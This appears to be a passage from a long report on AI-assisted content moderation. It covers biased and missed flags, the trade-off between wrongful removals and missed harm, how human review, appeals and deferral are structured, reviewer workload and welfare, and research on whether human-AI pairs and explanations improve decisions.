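### Who gets the wrong flags

Classifiers make more mistakes about people whose language differs from what the labellers expected. They can misread reclaimed slurs, and Dietrich (2024) notes in *AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks* that they can also misread insults that some minority groups use as greetings. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the group named in a comment can change its score.

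Labels for less widely used languages and dialects are often poor. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because few annotators spoke them.

EFF also says that platforms repeatedly misclassify LGBTQ+ content as sexually explicit. The German article *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta's unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse the company of censorship. Showing that Meta treats these accounts differently would require comparing their ban rate with that of otherwise similar accounts.

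There is more evidence on Arabic. In May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa because its algorithms had mistaken the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites, for the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group.

In July 2026, EFF attributed a 77 percent error rate to Meta's algorithms. This is the best-known figure, and an earlier EFF article dates the internal document behind it to 2020. *The Facebook Papers* (2021), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, is consistent with this, as it dates the leaked files to late 2020. News organisations began publishing stories from the files in October 2021.

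The AP journalists whose story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the 77 percent to human moderators. They reported that contractors, most of them Moroccan, were confused by some 30 dialects of Arabic and flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time. Their account is probably closer to the source, since they had access to redacted copies of the files. If it is right, the figure is evidence about reviewers who work outside their own dialect and can't show that automation is worse than human review.

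The BSR report suggests that Meta's algorithms reproduced the errors of reviewers who lacked linguistic and cultural knowledge. BSR also found that Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect.

It is also unclear whether the 77 percent is the share of terrorism flags that were wrong or the share of inoffensive posts under review that moderators flagged. Neither would mean that Facebook deleted 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts. Other leaked documents also show high error rates in Arabic moderation. Reviewers misjudged one set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90 percent of the time, and Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed.

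For *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. About 60 percent of annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71 percent thought Facebook should have left them up. The gap suggests that some annotators objected to the rules themselves, and a more accurate classifier would only enforce those rules more consistently. Users chose which posts to submit, so the study doesn't provide an error rate for Arabic posts as a whole.

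### What missed harm costs

People harmed by a post that a classifier scored too low may never learn of the error, so false negatives lead to fewer appeals and complaints than wrongful bans.

For abused children, the harm can last for decades. The New York Times' *Child Abusers Run Rampant as Tech Companies Look the Other Way* (2019) describes two sisters whose father had posted images of their abuse online ten years earlier. They still feared being recognised, so one wore hoodies and grew out her bangs, and the other dyed her hair. Matching can't find a child whose images nobody has reported, but Google's classifier can. For that reason, an NCMEC manager called its ability to spot new images an example of the system working as it should. Switching the classifier off would have spared Mark and Cassio but left some abused children undiscovered.

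Missed material can appear in paid advertising. Kanchwala's *No System Perfect, Our Review Process May Not Detect All Policy Violations* reports on a BBC investigation in which Instagram showed ads linked to CSAM to a test account in India. Meta removed the flagged content and disabled accounts, but called the BBC's description "categorically inaccurate".

Hate speech can drive its targets out of public debate. Dietrich argues that they may stay silent for fear of attack, and that prejudice can keep others from understanding what they mean. Their audience then loses the chance to hear them. Leaving hate speech up can therefore restrict free expression, just as wrongly removing a post does.

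Failing to detect harmful content can hurt a whole society. Facebook acknowledged internally that it had failed to stop the spread of hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar whose persecution the US has described as ethnic cleansing. In 2020 the company had no classifier for misinformation in Burmese or for hate speech in Oromo and Amharic, two Ethiopian languages, according to a leaked document that TechCentral describes. In Afghanistan it had no list of local slurs in Dari and Pashto to build filters from. Nobody knows how much violence better detection would have prevented.

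Company figures can hide missed harm. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes a disclosure letter in which Haugen says that Facebook reported finding over 90 percent of identified hate speech proactively, while internal records showed that it removed as little as 3 to 5 percent of all hate speech. Both figures can be true. If Facebook removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts, and its software found 38 of those 40 before any user complained, the proactive rate is 95 percent and the removal rate is 4 percent.

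### Why reducing one error increases the other

Harmful and harmless posts can look alike, so their scores overlap. Any threshold within the overlap lets some harmful posts through and catches some harmless ones. Suppose a platform has 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless posts, and gets these results:

| Removal threshold | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 2,000 |
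| 0.80 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 40 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 spares 260 harmless posts and leaves another 300 harmful ones online.

The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *M* be the harm of missing a harmful post, *W* the harm of acting on a harmless one, and *p* a calibrated score. Leaving the post alone does an average harm of *p* × *M*, and acting on it does (1 − *p*) × *W*. Acting is the less harmful choice if

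*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If wrongly demoting a post is a quarter as bad as missing a harmful one, the platform should demote posts that score above 0.2. Meta's 95 percent threshold for banning advertisers would be right if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a miss. A score that justifies demotion may therefore be far too low for a ban or a police report. For child abuse material, both kinds of mistake are terrible. The formula depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so it can produce a threshold at which many innocent people face an extremely damaging accusation.

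The trade-off holds for a given classifier with given information. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, as Meta says its new models do, and a worse one can increase both. *Does AI Understand Arabic?* (Elswah, 2024) describes the moderation of Arabic as inconsistent, with some harmless posts removed and some violating posts left up. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems. More context can help too, but even a perfect image classifier could not have detected the nurse's request to Mark's family.

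### How opacity keeps errors in place

Users can't explain a photo if they don't know which photo caused the ban. None of the users in the BBC's report who were banned for child sexual exploitation knew which post had broken the rules. Lucia, a 21-year-old from Texas, wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. A great-grandmother who spoke to Boston 25 News suspected a photo of herself with her first great-grandchild. People whose posts a platform has demoted may not even know there is anything to contest, which was part of the dispute in the Dutch case *Mekić v X*.

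People who are wrongly flagged need to know the reason for the flag, and they also need someone who will consider their response. Mark correctly guessed why Google had closed his account and explained the photos, but Google still refused his appeal.

People also change how they write when they have to guess what triggers a flag. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Facebook took down his page anyway, and he had to start again for the 17th time.

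Reviewers face a similar problem when they see only a post and its score. If a post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque scores high for terrorism, nothing shows them that the system has confused the mosque with an armed group. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect or the place may look for a threat and read one into an ordinary phrase. If the system showed that the name had triggered the flag, a reviewer who knew the mosque could dismiss the flag at once.

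Meta restored several accounts soon after a journalist contacted it. Lucia got hers back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, and ABC7 News helped the owner of a children's gym and a 19-year-old recover theirs (*7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*). Meta could evidently correct these bans, but its ordinary appeals process had not done so.

Even the company may struggle to explain a mistake. On the day of the No Kings suspension, Meta's spokesman attributed it to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had then wrongly suspended the account.

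An auditor looking for a pattern needs to know how often the system is wrong for each language or group. Complaints to journalists and regulators don't provide these error rates, because they leave out the correct decisions. In Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting his reach and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that the electoral prosecutor's office told the court that the errors had differed between the candidates, which undermined this explanation, and that Meta had not fully complied with an order to explain how its AI tool treated content about each of them. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell bias from a series of accidents.

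## How human review is built into the process

People can correct a moderation system at six points: when they write the policy, label the training examples, set the thresholds, review posts before the platform acts, recheck samples of decisions afterwards, and decide appeals. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, treats policy-setting and enforcement as separate stages. Because a policy affects every post on the platform and reviewers usually decide about one post at a time, a bad rule causes far more wrong decisions than reviewers can reverse.

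### Policy, labels and thresholds

Some of the annotators who judged Facebook's deleted Arabic posts for Magdy and colleagues seem to have objected to the rules themselves. Reviewers can't resolve that objection, because their job is to apply the rules. Policy staff can fix a rule that is unfair or badly drafted, but that doesn't help an author whose post the classifier misreads.

Staff can change what the classifier has learned by labelling more posts and retraining it. If it keeps flagging a reclaimed slur, for example, they can label several hundred friendly uses as harmless. But labels can't supply information that isn't in the post, such as a nurse's request for the photos that Google flagged.

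Whoever sets the thresholds can accept more wrongful removals to miss less harm, or the reverse, but can't correct the scores. If a joke scores 0.9 and a real threat scores 0.7, any threshold low enough to remove the threat will also remove the joke.

### Review, rechecking and appeals

A reviewer who sees a post before the platform acts can stop it from acting on a harmless post that the classifier flagged by mistake. But reviewers don't see harmful posts that scored too low to enter the queue, unless a user reports them. While posts wait for review, the platform can leave them up, which lets more people see real threats, or hide them, which deprives harmless authors of viewers.

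Staff can measure how often the system is wrong by rechecking a random sample of its past decisions. If they recheck 10,000 removals and find 240 mistakes, the error rate is about 2.4 percent, give or take 0.3 points. They can restore those 240 posts, but if the platform removed 10 million posts in that period, roughly 240,000 wrongly removed posts are still down. A language that accounts for 0.5 percent of removals would contribute only about 50 posts to the sample. With one mistake among 50, staff couldn't tell an error rate of 2 percent from one of 6 percent, so they have to sample more heavily from languages with few removals. They also need to check a separate sample of posts that stayed up, to find harmful posts the system missed.

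Platforms can also queue the most doubtful removals for rechecking, though these may not get reviewed. In one case, two reviewers read a news post about the Taliban as praise for a terrorist organisation. According to the Oversight Board, Meta put the removal in a queue for rechecking, but nobody reviewed it there. Meta restored the post and reversed the strike only after the Board selected the case.

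Appeals, which EU law requires platforms to offer, let users provide information that only they have. Appeals work only for decisions that someone knows about and contests, so they seldom help people whose posts a platform has demoted without telling them.

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including posts that platforms should have removed (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases in one period and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably much lower. A successful appeal usually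 corrects only one decision, so staff have to use the result to improve the labels or the policy to prevent similar mistakes.

### The Pakistani parliament speech

The video of the Pakistani politician who said that officials should be hanged went through several of these stages. A small Urdu-language news outlet posted it on 16 May 2023, days after the arrest of former prime minister Imran Khan, and people shared it about 20,000 times. Between June and September, Meta's systems flagged it 45 times and created a report each time.

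According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's regular reviewers dealt with only two of the 45 reports about the post. One reviewer found no violation, but a later reviewer decided it broke the rule against violence and incitement. The post stayed up because the outlet belonged to cross-check, a Meta programme that gives posts from certain accounts an additional review. Meta might well have removed the post at this point if the outlet had not been in the programme.

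Meta's policy and subject specialists then found no violation, and the company referred the case to the Board, which agreed with them. Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) quotes the politician as wanting "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats" hanged. But he was comparing Pakistan's crisis to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and he counted himself among those to be sacrificed. Experts told the Board that Pakistani politicians often use such language to draw attention to an issue. The Board concluded that he was speaking figuratively and had named no specific targets.

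The Board also relied on an exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat, because the outlet was reporting the speech and did not endorse it. When the outlet posted the video, this exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidance for reviewers. If Meta had removed the post, the outlet could not have known to cite the exception in an appeal. Meta has since added the exception to its public rules.

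To judge the post properly, a reviewer had to understand Urdu, follow the whole speech, know something about Pakistani politics and remember the exception. The specialists and the Board had the time and expertise to do this, but no platform can give every flagged post this much attention. The Board published its decision almost eleven months after the post appeared and two months after the election that made the speech topical.

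### Which posts are worth reviewing

A review is worthwhile if it adds less loss than the mistakes it is likely to prevent. Suppose we assign a loss of 4 to a wrong removal, 1 to a missed harmful post, and 0.3 to a review that always reaches the right answer. Let *p* be a post's calibrated harm score. Without a review, leaving the post up has an average loss of *p*, and removing it has an average loss of 4(1 − *p*).

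| *p* | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.20 | Leave up |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Review (0.30) |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Review (0.30) |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Review (0.30) |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Remove |

Leaving the post up is worse than sending it to review if *p* is above 0.3. Removing it is worse than sending it to review if 4(1 − *p*) is above 0.3, which means *p* is below 0.925. The platform should therefore send posts with *p* between 0.3 and 0.925 to reviewers, leave lower-scoring posts up and remove higher-scoring ones automatically.

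Human review helps most when the estimated probability that a post is harmful is 0.8, where leaving the post up and removing it are equally bad on average. This is higher than 0.5, where the classifier is least sure, because wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as missing a harmful one.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If their mistakes add an average of 0.1 to the cost of a review, the total cost is 0.4, and the range of scores that justify a review shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.9. A post with a score of 0.35 is then better left up without a review, even though about one in three such posts is harmful.

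### Learning to defer

Reviewers aren't equally good at judging every kind of post, as the calculation assumes. In an approach called learning to defer, software learns from past decisions which posts people judge better than the model does. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of ways to combine human and machine decisions, defines the loss that training should minimise. In simplified form it is

system loss = (1 − *r*) × machine's loss + *r* × person's loss

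where *r* is 0 if the machine decides and 1 if it hands the post to a person. Each loss measures how far that decision is from the correct label. Engineers can train the classifier first and the rule for handing over posts afterwards, or train both together.

Suppose the classifier correctly judges 70 percent of the posts in a certain dialect, while the available reviewers, who speak a different dialect, correctly judge only 60 percent. Because the classifier gives these posts middling scores, a rule based on thresholds would send them to the reviewers and cause more mistakes. A system that had learned to defer would leave them to the classifier or, if it could choose among reviewers, send them to someone who knew the dialect. It could also send reviewers friendly uses of a slur that the classifier gives a confident score of 0.95, if people usually judge them correctly.

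The method needs posts that have both a correct label and a reviewer's answer. For a post like the Pakistani video, specialists would have to provide the correct label.

### When there are too few reviewers

In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, according to company figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024; later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*). That is 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Even if each reviewer judged 1,500 posts a day for 20 days a month, together they would see less than 1 percent of the total.

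Lykouris and Weng account for this shortage by modelling the queue. Earlier work on learning to defer usually assumed that a review has a fixed cost and produces an immediate answer. With a limited number of reviewers, every post added to the queue delays the others. If that delay adds 0.2 to the cost of a review in the example, the total rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only posts between 0.6 and 0.85 are worth reviewing. Fixed thresholds can't adjust to changes in the delay, so reviewers fall behind when many doubtful posts arrive at once and miss chances to correct mistakes when few arrive.

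Lykouris and Weng also criticise platforms for choosing posts for review by their average expected harm. Suppose every type A post causes 0.1 units of harm. Half of type B posts cause 10 units of harm and the other half do 6 units of good, but the classifier can't tell them apart. Type B posts cause 2 units of harm on average, so a platform that goes by averages would remove them all. Half of these removals would be mistakes that each lose 6 units of good, an average loss of 3 per type B post. A platform should therefore have people review type B first. Type A is much closer to the borderline, but reviewing it would never change the decision because every type A post is harmful.

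The BACID method estimates how much a platform would lose by deciding each post without a review and multiplies this by how long people will keep viewing the post. It sends the post to reviewers only if the weighted result exceeds the delay that one more post would cause. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how difficult each type is to review.

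Lykouris and Weng compared BACID with an ideal system that has the same number of reviewers. If a platform leaves every post to AI or sends every post to people, its shortfall from that ideal can grow in proportion to the longest time that posts stay in view. BACID's shortfall grows at most with the square root of that time, so when the time increases 100-fold, the limit on the shortfall rises only tenfold. In simulations, BACID also did substantially better than methods that don't account for the review queue.

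A review also produces a label that can improve later decisions, so Meta's 2021 ranking system gave posts higher priority when their scores had been little tested. Lykouris and Weng argue that such methods still consider only a review's effect on the post being reviewed. A second version of their method therefore reserves a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time whose label would be especially informative.

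In this model, reviewers always find the true answer. Meta's two reviewers in the Pakistani case reached conflicting decisions, so at least one of them was wrong. A real platform would therefore gain less from its reviews than the model predicts.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

Another approach is to let people choose in advance the cases in which they trust the model. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this with keyword rules in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Moderators on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, can already use a tool that reports or deletes every comment containing a chosen word. Under conditional delegation, the system reports a comment only if it contains the chosen word and the model classifies it as toxic.

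Lai and colleagues had a practical reason to look for something better than the model alone. They had run a version of it on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

The researchers trained the model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments and recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half of the recruits wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, which differed from the training data. The model's F1 score was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and 0.6 on Reddit. Even when the researchers raised its threshold to 0.93, only 58 percent of its flags on Reddit were correct.

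The participants searched for words, read the comments that came up and submitted at least ten rules each. They earned a bonus for toxic comments that their rules reported and lost some of it for harmless ones. Lai and colleagues divided them into four groups for each site:

- One group saw the model's verdict on each comment.
- Another also saw highlights of the words on which the model had based its verdict.
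- A third saw the verdicts, the highlights and a list of the 15 words that the model used most often.
- The last saw nothing from the model and wrote ordinary keyword rules.

On both sites, the model was more precise when it acted only within people's rules than when it worked alone. On Wikipedia, this delegation also beat ordinary keyword rules. Participants could even use "you" effectively, though it is a poor keyword by itself, because the model was good at telling personal attacks from other uses of the word.

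On Reddit, delegation did not beat the keyword rules. The group that saw a list of the words that most influenced the model did worse than the group without the model, measured by the combined precision of each person's rules. The list probably led people to choose common swearwords that Reddit users often write without meaning harm. Explanations helped people write rules faster, but there was no evidence that they improved the rules.

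The participants weren't experienced moderators, who might have written better rules. The study also didn't count the toxic comments that fell outside the rules, which someone would have to deal with on a real platform. But the approach gives moderators some control over a black-box model without requiring them to understand it. They can show users exactly where they trust the model, though they still can't explain why it classified a particular comment as toxic.

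### Reviewer numbers and languages

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report how they moderate content. TikTok's latest report covers the first half of 2026. The company removed about 104 million uploads for breaking its rules, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review (Drecksler, 2026). People were involved in the remaining removals, about 6 million.

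According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that the automated share was 93.8 percent in the second half of 2025 and that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions proved correct. If the other 2.4 percent were wrong and the rate stayed the same in 2026, TikTok's systems wrongly removed more than 2 million uploads in six months. People would have to find these mistakes through rechecking or appeals, since nobody had reviewed the uploads before they were removed.

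TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41 percent fewer than the 6,354 it had two years earlier. The total was 64 higher than in late 2025, so the cuts had taken place by then. Meta has been cutting moderation staff too.

The total number of moderators doesn't show whether they can read the posts they review. In early 2024, TikTok's EU workforce was still growing, but it had fewer moderators for English, French and German than before and more who weren't assigned to any language (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). It had no dedicated moderators for Maltese or Irish, both official EU languages.

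Under the DSA, platforms also have to submit statements of reasons for individual moderation decisions to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million of these statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the European Economic Area. Decisions that relied more on automation also tended to be faster. But the database doesn't include language-specific data, so outsiders can't use it to check whether Maltese speakers get less human review than German speakers.

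Platforms now have to use a common format for their reports, which the European Commission says makes it easier to compare how many decisions they make about, for example, scams or the protection of minors. Comparisons still need care. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which X said it had removed over 2 million hate speech posts and that automated systems alone had handled only 0.25 percent of them. TikTok's 94.1 percent covers every kind of violation, including many that are easier to recognise than hate speech, but the gap is so wide that the companies' policies on automation probably account for part of it.

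### Working conditions

A reviewer can take part in every decision and still have little influence. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research from several disciplines and identifies 14 factors that influence whether people are meaningfully involved in automated moderation decisions. It finds that researchers define "human in the loop" very differently and don't yet understand well enough what makes such decisions good. Mahlow offers the factors as a basis for assessing existing and planned systems, which is a more demanding test than checking whether a person approved the decision.

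Moderators often have little time to review each item. According to the University of Queensland (2025), moderators in India told its researcher Chatterjee that they routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. They judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, using long guidelines that platforms often treat as trade secrets. Chatterjee found that they commonly chose whichever decision took the least time.

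A reviewer who has twenty seconds per item can't watch all of a two-minute speech, find out what a reference to the Nile means in Pakistani politics, or read a detailed explanation of the harm score and compare it with the post. If a platform adds explanations without reducing the number of items per shift, reviewers have more to read in the same time. They may then rely even more on the system's suggestion, a problem known as automation bias.

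Automation can also make the remaining work harder. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes how platforms leave the most difficult cases to people. Many of these people work for contractors in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. If software removes the obvious spam, the average remaining post takes longer to judge. A target of 1,500 items then gives moderators even less of the time they need.

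Park and colleagues cite studies that link regular exposure to violent and hateful material with burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The extent of the damage is hard to measure. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) compares 12 clinical and research measures and lists the countries and languages in which researchers have validated them. A questionnaire that works well for English speakers in the United States may give misleading results for moderators in Nairobi or Manila.

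### Softening what reviewers see

Earlier researchers tried to protect reviewers by blurring images or turning them grey. This improved reviewers' emotional responses without making their decisions less accurate. Hateful text is harder to blur because its meaning causes the distress. Park and colleagues therefore built HateBuffer, which covers the name of the targeted group and uses a language model to replace offensive expressions with milder ones. Reviewers can click to see the original words.

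In a test of the tool, 80 people played moderators at a fictional news site and judged 100 comments. A control group saw the original comments. A second group saw them with the targets covered, and a third saw them with the offensive expressions softened. The fourth group used the complete tool, which made both changes and let them reveal the original words.

Reviewers were about as accurate with the changes as without them, getting between 75 and 80 percent of the comments right in every group. The groups that saw softened wording caught slightly more of the hate speech. None of the changes reduced tiredness or negative feelings, contrary to what Park and colleagues had expected. In interviews, participants still described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the original words and kept them from getting used to hateful opinions. One simulated task can't show whether the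 tool would protect someone who reads such comments every day for years.

People who saw the altered comments also rated the hate speech as less severe. If a platform trains its ranking system on reviewers' severity ratings, the altered comments could lead the system to rank hateful posts too low. The platform could avoid this by having reviewers reveal the original comment before rating its severity, but they would then lose some of the protection.

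## Whether human reviewers working with AI decide better

A person and a model working together should decide better than either would alone. Suppose a platform's model classifies 90 percent of posts correctly, its reviewers 80 percent, and reviewers who see the model's suggestions 86 percent. The suggestions help the reviewers, but the platform would make fewer mistakes if it used the model alone.

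Researchers call it augmentation when a person working with a model decides better than the person would alone, and synergy when the pair also does better than the model alone. Most experiments don't measure how well the model does alone, so they can't show synergy.

### Pairs usually do worse than the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments used different tasks and scoring systems, so the researchers converted every result into a common measure, Hedges' *g*. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, it is

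*g* = (pair's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary. If reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points.

Pairs of humans and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as moderators usually do. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs outperformed the better partner by 0.19, but there were too few such results to rule out chance.

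The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. One team had used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

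Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it can't and so overrule the AI when it is right.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone.

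AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. They included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the models in these experiments are probably older than the ones platforms use now.

Both averages combine experiments with very different results. In the 2026 data, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Conditional delegation, in which moderators choose in advance where to trust the model, divides the work this way. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 data they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

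Meta says its new systems make fewer mistakes than its reviewers. If that is true of the posts its reviewers see, moderation is more like spotting fake hotel reviews than identifying birds. But platforms usually send people the posts that are difficult for the model, and a model that classifies 95 percent of all posts correctly may classify only 60 percent of those correctly.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

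Reviewers can accept a model's suggestions when they should reject them, which is called automation bias, or reject good suggestions because a machine made them, which is called algorithm aversion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias also makes people overlook problems that a system hasn't flagged, and its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

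Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of mistake in an experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Participants looked at tables from company reports and saw a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI". They had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They calculated

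undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This small extra task made them reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10 percent had no clear effect. Whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

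Accepting a wrong suggestion doesn't prove automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake without the AI. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelt figures but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to recognise. Many of them probably didn't know the answer. To separate ignorance from automation bias, researchers need a comparison group without AI or a record of each person's judgement before and after seeing the advice.

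Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so distrust raised scores. Sceptics also rejected more of the right suggestions, which would cause many more mistakes with a model that is usually right. The result therefore doesn't show that a platform needs sceptical reviewers.

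Let *a* be the share of the model's suggestions that are right, *U* the rate of undercorrection and *O* the rate of overcorrection. For a simple choice between removing a post and leaving it up, the pair makes fewer mistakes than the model if

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *U*) > *a* × *O*

The left side is the share of posts on which the reviewer corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the reviewer spoils a good decision. Suppose reviewers accept 30 percent of wrong suggestions and reject 10 percent of right ones. For 1,000 posts, this gives:

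| Model's suggestions that are right | Model's mistakes | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected | Pair's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 300 | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| 950 | 50 | 15 | 95 | 110 |

The same reviewers nearly halve the weaker model's mistakes but more than double the stronger model's. They stop reducing mistakes once the model is right 87.5 percent of the time. A platform can calculate this threshold for its own reviewers, but it has to use the model's accuracy on the posts they review.

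### Explanations and moderators' speed

Most experiments on AI advice use people recruited online. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, a messaging and photo-sharing app. Each of them judged 2,400 English posts, in three sets of 800:

- In one set, they saw only the post.
- In another, they also saw the rule that the post had supposedly broken.
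- In a third, they saw the post with labelled highlights, for example marking "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

The moderators averaged about 18 seconds per post. Showing them the rule didn't change this, and 12 percent of them said they had ignored it completely. The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent, which is about half an hour a day for someone who reviews 1,500 posts daily.

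Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, and accuracy didn't fall even on posts where the researchers had deliberately attached a wrong explanation. Experienced moderators may know the rules too well for a bad explanation to mislead them. In a survey afterwards, 84 percent preferred the labelled highlights.

People had written and edited the explanations, and 80 percent of the posts came with a correct one. The best model at the time produced correct labels far less often. The experiment therefore shows how much time good explanations can save, but a platform would save less with a model whose explanations are often wrong.

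The results also can't show whether the moderators improved on the AI. Nine in ten posts in the experiment were hateful according to the dataset's labels, so a system that called every post a violation would have scored 90 percent. Individual moderators working without explanations scored between 73 and 92 percent. But crowdworkers supplied the labels, and a trained moderator who disagreed with one may well have been right.

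### Explanations, accuracy and trust

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need to compare people who see AI advice with people who see the same advice and an explanation. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), participants who had AI advice with explanations reported more fake news than those who had no help. But they did not do significantly better than participants who saw the advice alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

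Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Participants judged news articles with the help of a truthfulness rating presented as an AI's. Some saw only the rating, some also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and some saw a written explanation. The written explanations made the crowdworkers more accurate, but not the journalists. Explanations also increased trust in the system, and some crowdworkers trusted it blindly when it was wrong.

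*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that seems to draw on the same experiment, reports that people found the explanations clear and useful but didn't consistently make better decisions. Accuracy varied more among people who saw written explanations than among those who saw only the rating. The explanations came from human fact-checkers, not from a model.

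The most favourable results come from *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), which describes two online experiments, one on COVID-19 and one on politics. Explanations generally helped people detect misinformation. How much they helped depended on whether the explanation based on content agreed with the one based on social information, and on which one people saw first.

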